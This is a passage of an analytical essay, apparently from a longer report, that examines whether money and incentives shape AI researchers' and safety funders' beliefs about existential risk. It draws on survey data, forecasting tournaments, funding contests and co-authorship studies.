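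LeCun and Aschenbrenner had both published their forecasts before they raised money on them. People who sincerely believe a forecast often invest in it, so a shareholding can be the result of an opinion as well as a reason for keeping it. Now that they have investors, though, both have more to lose by changing their minds, LeCun by announcing that language models were enough after all and Aschenbrenner by announcing that progress was about to stall.

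## Whether researchers' beliefs follow their interests

LeCun and Aschenbrenner have both raised money based on their forecasts, but two people can't show how often money shapes belief. If it often does, researchers' opinions should vary with who pays them, but the accusations in this dispute predict different patterns. If company money makes researchers complacent, those at AI companies should worry less about extinction than those at universities. If talk of extinction is advertising that employees have come to believe, company researchers should worry more. If philanthropic money makes people more alarmed, those who work for AI safety charities should worry more than either group. Surveys can test these predictions, but two large surveys from 2024 appear to disagree about how worried researchers are overall.

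### Two surveys from 2024

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace runs, surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Most were academics who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Alexander reported that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and that 72 percent wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

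O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran their own survey that summer. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, published in March 2026, they found that only 3.4 percent of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | Every author the team could contact from leading AI conferences and journals (about 20,000 people in 2023) | 99,516 authors of AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, picked at random |
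| Responses analysed | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% in the 2023 round | 4.3% |
| Payment | $50 in the 2023 round | None |
| Question | The probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Over half gave at least 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |

The UCL team reported a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished. The team analysed only the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, or 4.3 percent of those invited.

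Each team criticised the other's method. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace called the UCL method worse in most relevant ways, pointing to its lower response rate, the exclusion of a fifth of completed surveys and the lack of any reported effort to measure whether respondents were typical. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. Both have a point, but neither criticism explains the gap between 3 percent and more than half, which comes mostly from the difference in the questions.

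### How both results can be true

Respondents to the UCL question could name only their biggest worry, while the AI Impacts question required everyone to estimate the chance of extinction. Someone could therefore take extinction seriously without naming it in response to the UCL question. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, rather than damp or the mortgage, but all of them could estimate the chance of a fire if asked, and most have insurance.

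The UCL team also split related fears into separate categories. It sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, giving each answer up to three. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk, although one answer under disempowerment feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which is close to what AI Impacts asked about. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4 percent of answers, since some answers may belong to more than one. Adding two vaguer categories, "advanced AI" and "safety", would raise that maximum to 12 percent, slightly more than the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6 percent. But the other categories also grow when grouped, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse or careless use.

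Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presented the UCL results to a general audience and answered its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that answer, because it would not have recorded a researcher's worry about extinction if that was their second-greatest worry. Many headlines about AI Impacts' work overstated the concern, announcing that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts itself thought that literal extinction might account for a small part of the probability people gave.

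Researchers can also expect AI to do a lot of good and still think it might end in disaster. In the UCL survey, 87 percent said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks or balanced them. In the journal version of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace reported that 48 percent of the researchers who thought human-level AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

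There is still some tension between the two samples' answers. A homeowner who put the chance of a fire at 10 percent would probably mention it. If the researchers in both samples had the same opinions, at least 38 percent would give extinction or disempowerment a 10 percent chance or more but name something else as their greatest worry, even on the generous count of 12 percent. Some may think the danger is far off, or that they can do nothing about it. Others may have given a number only because they were asked for one.

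*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an October 2026 event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, similarly reports that some AI researchers, if asked, say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before". This complicates any test of the incentive claim, because a good salary might leave a researcher's probability estimate unchanged and only make it less pleasant to dwell on. Bengio described roughly this when he recalled looking the other way. A survey that asks for probabilities would miss that effect.

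### Company researchers and university researchers

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether worry depends on the employer. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was at least 5 percent among both industry and university researchers. This fits Alexander's claim that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and it counts against the idea that company money makes researchers either much less or much more worried.

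Surveys comparing researchers in industry and academia can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Most people answer questions about the probability of a catastrophe with round numbers like 1, 5 or 10 percent, so two groups can have the same median even if one is noticeably more worried. "Industry" is also a crude category. It includes both an engineer who builds stock-control software for a supermarket and a researcher who has $5 million in Anthropic shares. Many academics have a stake in the companies too, because they consult for them or hope to work there.

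O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' worries to vary with their employers' incentives, and tested this. They found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. None of the firms' researchers named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with 2 percent of those at universities. Critics of the industry would predict both results. But firm researchers were also more likely to worry about hype (7 percent against 4 percent) and about jobs (9 percent against 7 percent). Companies profit from hype, so if researchers' worries simply followed their employers' interests, those in firms would worry about it less.

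The team reported no difference between sectors in worry about existential risk, but its survey was unlikely to detect a small one. Only 23 percent of the sample worked outside universities and research organisations, so roughly 850 of the written answers came from industry or government. At the overall rate of 3.4 percent, about 29 of those would mention existential risk, so a gap of one percentage point between sectors could easily be chance.

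A question about training data provides a better test because the companies' interest is obvious. Many of them train their models on text and images without asking the creators, and a rule against this could cost them a great deal. If employees absorbed their employers' interests, they should oppose such a rule much more than academics do. Yet 43 percent of industry researchers said companies should need explicit permission from the original creators, compared with 47 percent of academics, and answers did not vary significantly between the sectors. Employees may, however, find it easier to disagree with their company about copyright than about whether its work could kill everyone.

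Researchers' beliefs about the technology mattered more. The UCL team asked whether "artificial general intelligence", which it left undefined, was inevitable. Just over half agreed and about a quarter disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2 percent about hype. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 1 percent and 10 percent. These differences are what we would expect if people mostly worry about things they think will happen. However, people who thought general AI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the belief doesn't lead everyone to caution.

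Knowledge of the arguments may also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent of respondents had heard of Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, but 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Sceptics may be less concerned because they haven't studied the arguments, as risk advocates can claim, or people who are already worried may read more about them. Some of the best-informed people in the debate, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, are sceptics.

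Researchers' views may also reflect professional habit rather than self-interest. At the FAR.AI event, the academics were more reluctant to speculate than the other attendees, who discussed questions such as how to stop a future AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* attributes the academics' caution to the damage that early overpromising did to the field's reputation, a motive that doesn't depend on who pays their salaries.

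The survey history also fits poorly with the idea that money sets opinion. In AI Impacts surveys, the median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, and 5 or 10 percent on every version of the question in 2022 and 2023. Over those years, both philanthropic spending on AI safety and salaries at AI companies grew greatly, and it would be quite a coincidence if their effects had cancelled out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2 percent from a different team's 2019 survey. The 2024 result may show a rise in worry, though perhaps a small one, since between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, had already put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 percent or more in 2023.

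By 2026 many researchers were also willing to say that their own field should slow down, or at least be able to. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that the plaintiffs in the antitrust lawsuit later cited. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who both have a lot to lose if AI companies lose value.

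Like Amodei, the signatories voiced concern despite a large stake. But their signatures are weak evidence about company employees in general, because only a small share of employees signed, and nobody knows how many of the others read the statement and disagreed. Signing also required little sacrifice, since the statement didn't commit any company to slowing down.

### Who paid for the AI Impacts surveys

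Critics have applied the incentive claim to the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and from Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers suspected the funding had influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions. He thought many were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

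Grace replied that somebody should find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that she had written one of the best pieces against the risk argument. In the *FAQ* she added that money for such surveys had been easy to find, so AI Impacts had little reason to please its funders. Much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, to make the sample more representative. She argued that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

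That is a reasonable defence against the charge of rigging the results, but not against the milder charge that donors who care about extinction pay for surveys about it, while nobody pays as much to ask thousands of researchers about algorithmic discrimination. Money was probably easy to find because the subject interested the donors. This affects which results newspapers report, but it doesn't make those results wrong.

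Dietterich's refusal suggests a more serious problem, which is that the survey will exaggerate how worried researchers are if sceptics decline more often than worried people do. Suppose that 35 percent of all AI researchers would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, and that they are twice as likely as the rest to answer. This minority would then make up about 52 percent of respondents (0.70 ÷ 1.35).

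AI Impacts took several steps to prevent this bias. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of people who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, so few quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction, and their median estimate was also 5 percent. Some bias probably remains. When AI Impacts later asked people why they had declined, only 12 answered, and 2 objected to the consequences they expected from such research. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there might well have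 answered differently.

The wording is a bigger problem than the funding. AI Impacts gave three versions of the extinction question to separate random groups. In 2023 the median estimate was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, 5 percent for the same outcome within 100 years, and 10 percent for the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the third estimate should not be higher than the first. Mentioning a particular cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. None of the three versions required people to assume that anyone would build human-level AI, so Dietterich's objection to that assumption applies to other questions in the survey.

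Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, found a much larger effect in a 2023 study. They gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These people's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. A cut of that size would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

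Grace doubted that AI researchers make this kind of mistake. She argued that someone who believed the chance was tiny and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers, which would be odd if careful thought showed the chance to be tiny. Her reply makes it unlikely that most of the 5 percent answers are mistakes. But if a change in format can move some people's answers that far, it will be very hard to detect the effect of a salary, which might move them from 5 percent to 4.

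### Groups that gather because they are worried

People who work to prevent an AI catastrophe give the highest estimates of its probability. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before an invitation-only summit and agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent, with individual answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The median is five times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

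These leaders earn a living from the danger, so the incentive claim predicts the gap. The way guests were selected would also predict it, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent is unlikely to build a career on it or be invited. Critics within the movement complained that the organisers had chosen people who already shared a cluster of ideas, and that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

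A survey of an audience at Harvard University helps to separate the effect of self-selection from that of salaries. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's estimates of the risk before the event began. Their median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 percent, and their mean was 50.5 percent. AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent to the question from which the organisers adapted theirs. The comparison is rough, because the Harvard version specified that AI development was "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of free numbers, and AI had improved a lot in the meantime. Still, people who had merely chosen to spend an evening on the subject gave about twice the median of safety leaders, who are paid to work on it. Self-selection alone can therefore produce very high estimates, so salaries aren't needed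 to explain the safety leaders' 25 percent.

The leaders' spending preferences are more informative about interest, because people protecting their income could be expected to ask for more money for their own cause. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), their average answer was −0.14 for resources to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, and +0.78 for resources to address the danger of people using AI to seize power. Only 15 percent put technical safety research among the three areas that most needed extra money, and it ranked tenth out of 14. However, advocacy and policy ranked near the top, and some of the respondents presumably work on those. The question also left it unclear whether the total budget was fixed. The answers suggest that the leaders are arguing about how best to use the movement's money, which is some evidence that they take the problem seriously, but not evidence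 about whether the movement should have the money.

### Forecasters with little at stake

Another approach is to ask people who gain nothing from either answer, such as superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier competitions to predict political and economic events. Most have no career in AI or AI safety. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts on various dangers to humanity. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams, with prizes for accuracy and good arguments.

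After months of discussion, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. The institute counted extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 living people, so these figures leave out disempowerment and should be lower than those in AI Impacts' surveys. The eightfold gap between the groups is harder to explain, and a sceptic could attribute it to the experts' having careers in the subject. But the superforecasters may have been too ready to treat AI like the elections and border disputes on which they had built their reputations.

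The institute tried again in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. All the concerned participants were experts on AI or its risks, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read each other's arguments, questioned outside experts and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

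The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. The group with professional reasons to stay worried moved more, although 5 points is a small change and the sceptics had little room to fall. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned 40 percent, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, so much of their disagreement was about how soon such effects would come. People with no stake in AI were as hard to persuade as people with one, so a refusal to change one's mind on this question is weak evidence of a financial motive.

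The superforecasters' predictions about AI have since proved inaccurate. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that by 2025 an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters had expected and five years earlier than the experts had.

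Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who had less at stake, were further off. Someone with no stake in AI may also know little about it, and so misjudge how fast it is advancing. The superforecasters' error weakens their 0.38 percent risk estimate to the extent that the estimate depended on slow progress. It doesn't show that the experts' 3 percent was right, because a person can correctly predict how well AI will do at mathematics and still be wrong about whether a superintelligence would turn against people.

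### Following people as their stakes change

People choose their jobs partly because of what they already believe, which weakens every comparison between groups. Suppose researchers who joined AI companies put the chance of extinction at 6 percent on average, while those who stayed at universities put it at 10 percent. The new jobs may have changed people's minds if both groups averaged 8 percent before anyone moved, but not if the groups already averaged 6 and 10 percent. A single survey would give the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of what the researchers thought earlier.

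Researchers have done some of the necessary work by questioning the same experts more than once. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the first such follow-up for AI forecasts. On average, the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same experts repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), this may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise and show who responds best to new evidence.

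To test the incentive claim, a panel would also need to record each person's employer, grants and shareholdings, and keep the wording of its questions fixed. Its organisers would have to promise anonymity, because an employee who fears for her job may report her employer's opinion instead of her own. Comparing the anonymous answers with the same people's public statements would then show how much incentives change what people believe and how much they only keep people from saying it.

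Someone may join an AI company because they have started to worry less about the risks, or leave because they have started to worry more, so a change of job can look like the cause of a change in belief that came before it. The most useful cases are those in which a person's financial stake changes for reasons unrelated to their opinions. For example, two engineers who joined Anthropic a few months apart, one just before a large rise in its valuation and one just after, might do the same work but hold shares worth very different amounts. If those who joined before the rise became less worried as their shares gained value, while those who joined after it did not, it would be hard to explain the difference by anything but money. Most employees can't sell the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so anyone who wants to record their views before then has only a few months to do it.

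## Whether funding changes what the safety field concludes

Funding could shift a field's published conclusions even if no researcher ever changed their mind, because donors choose which projects go ahead, researchers choose which results to write up, and people who fail to get a grant often leave for other work. Even a good panel study of individual researchers would miss some of this. Medical researchers have measured this kind of effect in drug trials, but nobody has measured it in AI safety, where the evidence is patchier and mostly indirect.

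### A community that judges its own work

Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues at Princeton University began studying the AI safety field in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable Future Fund was spending heavily on it. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the community was already close-knit and well placed to have influence, and she wanted to see what a sudden influx of money would do. Their article, "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", published in the journal First Monday in 2024, is a qualitative study of the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. According to the abstract published by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they concluded that the community's ways of recruiting people and its ways of producing knowledge reinforce each other.

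For example, a student might join a reading group, follow online career advice into a job at an AI company, and spend evenings reading forum posts about making language models safer. By then the student's friends, career and sources of information all come from the same community. Ahmed also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

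Forums and prizes also give people status. Readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum vote on posts, and the votes a writer receives add up to a public score called karma. Established members of the field usually judge the prizes. One member complained that, without agreed measures of progress, people get ahead by inventing terminology and winning the approval of insiders. Another thought that defending the risk argument earned more karma than dismissing it. Researchers who built this separate system escaped what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* called academia's "baggage", but they may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

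Ahmed and her colleagues chose to study only one community, leaving out its rivals in AI ethics. Without a comparison, we can't tell which of these habits are unique to AI safety. Many young fields begin with a small group of people who train one another's students and cite one another's work, including fields whose conclusions turn out to be right. The study also doesn't show what members believed before they joined, or what they would have concluded with a different funder.

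The AI safety community lost Sam Bankman-Fried's funding when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Ahmed remembered asking her co-authors why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023, but it kept growing. This growth is only weak evidence that people's beliefs didn't depend on money, because other donors kept giving and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month.

The critics have had to create their own sympathetic outlet. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the special issue that contained Ahmed's article. They gathered papers about power in AI that had been hard to publish, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had discouraged them from naming power or seeming negative about the computing community. He may well be right, but critics also object to like-minded people reviewing one another's work in AI safety.

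### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous and safe methodology. In a forum post, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described how colleagues had received the paper. The two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disagreements, including over whether to publish it. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical, and the published text was version 28.

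Cremer says some reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. These reviewers, often senior scholars, said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get grants from sources such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cremer also says the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. Other people privately thanked the pair for saying things they wouldn't have dared to write.

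Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fears about funding were warranted. Their account is therefore evidence of what grantees expected, not of what funders did. Even mistaken fears can affect a field, because researchers who believe a donor punishes dissent may keep quiet.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, replied that it pained him that they had had to worry about funding, and offered to fund or otherwise encourage in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. Another commenter complained that people kept moving from "these concerns could be real" to "they are real". Other critics of the movement later answered that evidence of a chilling effect is hard to find because the people it silences never publish. That is true, but it means that a shortage of examples can't count against the claim that the effect exists, so anyone who makes that claim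 needs some other kind of evidence.

A survey method called a list experiment could estimate how many grantees have censored themselves without requiring any of them to admit it. Half of a random sample of grantees would see four harmless statements and report how many apply to them, but not which ones. The other half would see the same four statements and a fifth, such as "I have held back a criticism because of a funder". If the first group averaged 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 percent of grantees would have held something back.

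The case is also a poor guide to how the field treats people who think the risk argument is wrong, because Cremer and Kemp agreed with parts of the philosophy they criticised. They disputed how scholars study existential risk, not whether it exists. Someone who rejects the argument entirely might get a worse reception or be ignored. Comparing the 28 drafts would show whether the reviewers made the paper more accurate or only milder.

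Cremer proposed that the movement diversify its funding, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical work and make funding decisions more openly. The collapse of FTX seemed to strengthen the case for these changes. But *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows?* expresses surprise at how little public discussion they received afterward, even obviously worthwhile ones like whistleblower protection.

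### Who joins and who bothers to argue

A selection effect could make worry about extinction far more common in the safety field than among AI researchers generally, even if nobody ever silenced a critic. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 AI researchers are worried about extinction, and 40 percent of them join the safety field, along with 1 percent of the other 950. The field then has 20 worried members and about 10 others, so about two thirds of its members are worried, compared with 5 percent of all AI researchers.

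The imbalance grows when members of the field judge one another's papers and grant applications. A panel of three people picked at random from this field would have a 74 percent chance of including at least two who are worried, compared with less than 1 percent for a panel picked from the whole profession.

More money could raise or lower the share of the field that is worried. Suppose higher salaries raise the share who join to 60 percent among the worried researchers and 4 percent among the others. The field would then have 30 worried members and 38 others, so the worried share would fall to 44 percent. Generous funding can have this effect by attracting people who mainly want a good job. It would raise the worried share if donors supported only applicants who shared their concern.

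Selection also affects who writes. The blogger titotal, who is sceptical of AI risk, called the problem a "motivation gap" and argued roughly as follows:

1. People who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to work on the question full time, to persuade others and to prepare answers to objections.
2. People who think the danger is negligible have other things to worry about, such as climate change or poverty.
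3. The worried side will therefore produce more arguments, and better-prepared ones, whichever side is right.
4. The sceptics who do write will often have some other motive, such as anger, politics or amusement, so their criticism will tend to be hostile or careless.

Titotal compared this with religion. Christians go door to door and atheists don't, because atheists have little reason to spend Saturdays persuading strangers. Someone who used the quality of the visitors to decide whether God exists would really be measuring the visitors' motivation.

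Titotal didn't conclude that the less motivated side is usually right. The scientists who warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were right, and they were more motivated than those who thought it didn't matter. Money can also make up for a lack of motivation, as it did when fossil fuel companies paid people to deny climate change. Titotal expected AI companies to start funding sceptics if regulation threatened their profits. The industry's election spending in 2026 partly confirms this, although most of it went on fighting candidates and laws, not on research into whether the risk is real.

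Some readers objected that much of the early work on AI risk came from people who lost money and standing by doing it, and that paying an angry critic wouldn't make them rigorous. Others answered that good work requires motivation, even if motivation isn't enough. The argument about motivation is a good reason not to judge the two sides by how many articles each has produced. But it gives no way to estimate how many good sceptical arguments have gone unwritten, and it has become less important as the subject has grown famous. By 2026 a sceptic could expect a large audience, and researchers such as Narayanan and Kapoor had made their case at length.

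Critics can also get uneven attention. Titotal noted that a hostile TIME article about effective altruism provoked mass discussion on the EA Forum, while a careful academic paper by the philosopher David Thorstad against the idea of an intelligence explosion received modest upvotes and a few comments. If that is typical, critics have an incentive to be hostile, because it gets them more attention on the forum than rigorous argument does.

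### Prizes for changing the funders' minds

Some donors have offered to pay people who show them to be wrong. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions about AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, the fund's head, Beckstead, put the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control of AI at 15 percent, assuming somebody built human-level AI by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this figure to 7 or 35 percent, and more for larger changes.

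The terms slightly favoured sceptics, because lowering the fund's estimate from 15 percent to 7 percent required less evidence than raising it to 35 percent. The first change divides the odds by about 2.3, while the second multiplies them by about 3. Beckstead recognised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would admit a mistake, so the fund planned to have superforecasters look for deserving entries that its own staff had rejected. FTX went bankrupt before the December deadline, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes.

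Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest and did pay. It received 135 entries, and according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, it divided $225,000 among six winners. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed them:

| Winner | Prize | Subject or main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, in the next 30 years |
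| Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| Wheaton | $37,500 | The chance that an AI will by default hide bad goals from its trainers is under 1 percent |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | What comparable past cases imply about the chance of an AI catastrophe or takeover |
| Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people probably poses no existential risk |
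| Bates | $25,000 | How uncertainty about each step of the risk argument affects the overall estimate |

Schukraft, who organised the contest, wrote on the EA Forum that the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38 percent. Schukraft called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had already recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

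These payments are hard to reconcile with the charge that the field's largest funder pays only for alarming conclusions. But the contest seems to have had little effect on what the funder believed. Schukraft said the entries hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". Before the contest, the judges had put the chance of an existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrived by 2070, at anywhere from about 5 to about 50 percent. That range suggests the organisation didn't require its staff to agree on a number, although even the lowest estimate was high by superforecasters' standards.

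The judges may have resisted good arguments because of their own commitments, or the arguments may have been too weak to persuade them. Readers criticized several winning essays. Some said the essay on financial markets showed only that investors hadn't thought seriously about advanced AI. Others objected to how Bates averaged forecasters' estimates, and one said an ordinary average would have given a risk of 9.7 percent. Another commenter was "really quite upset" that the prizes made Open Philanthropy look less worried just as the problem was becoming urgent. In that case, the pressure to sound alarmed came from the funder's audience rather than the funder.

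Thorstad complained before the contest closed that all the judges worked for Open Philanthropy. He argued that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally appoint mostly outside experts, and that like-minded groups tend to reinforce their own opinions. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that the judges might fail to recognise an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview. But he said outsiders would find it harder to judge what would change Open Philanthropy's thinking. He was right about that, and the contest was a reasonable way for a donor to look for its own mistakes. It was a worse test of whether the donor was mistaken, because an argument could win only if the donor's staff appreciated it.

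The prizes were also small compared with salaries. The $225,000 averages about $1,700 for each of the 135 entries, and most entrants got nothing. Titotal had earned nothing from many sceptical articles. The $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute is better evidence of openness, because it could pay researchers for years to produce results that might embarrass the donor.

### Separation from AI ethics

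People outside the AI safety field could help correct its mistakes by working with its members. Many of those who dispute its priorities work in AI ethics, which studies harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classified authors by the mix of safety and ethics keywords in their papers and traced who had written with whom, excluding anyone with only one paper.

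Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category, far more than when they shuffled the category labels at random. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two categories. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a category rose to 90.7 percent.

The two fields are less separate than the 83.1 percent figure suggests, because 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had a mix of safety and ethics keywords. Specialists in any field also tend to write with their own colleagues. Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship, not funding, so their results can't show whether donors caused the separation. They do show that many safety researchers seldom write with the people most likely to question their priorities.

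*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers and describes catastrophic risks as "almost absent" from them. Of these papers, 72 percent are about three topics: working out what happens inside a model, attacking a model to find its faults, and training it to behave as intended. A paper on the inner workings of a model usually reports whether a technique succeeded and takes no position on whether AI will kill everyone. A donor who wanted frightening conclusions would get few of them from this work.

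Funders may still influence which questions researchers ask. According to *Whose Safety?*, 93.8 percent of safety papers rely on automated measurements, compared with 68.5 percent of ethics papers, and only about 1 percent study people. Researchers who work this way will probably miss harms that appear only when people use a system. Their preference for automated tests could come from donors, but it could also come from the machine learning and language technology conferences where they publish almost all their work, since such tests are normal there regardless of who funds the research.

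Much of the argument about extinction takes place on forums rather than in conference papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and suggested that a comprehensive study would analyse them in detail. Studies of conference papers alone can't show whether money has affected the conclusions in dispute.

Independent checks would make any bias easier to find, but they may be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. One person classified all the papers in this pilot study, and the sample is so small that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 percent.

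### How drug researchers measured the effect of sponsorship

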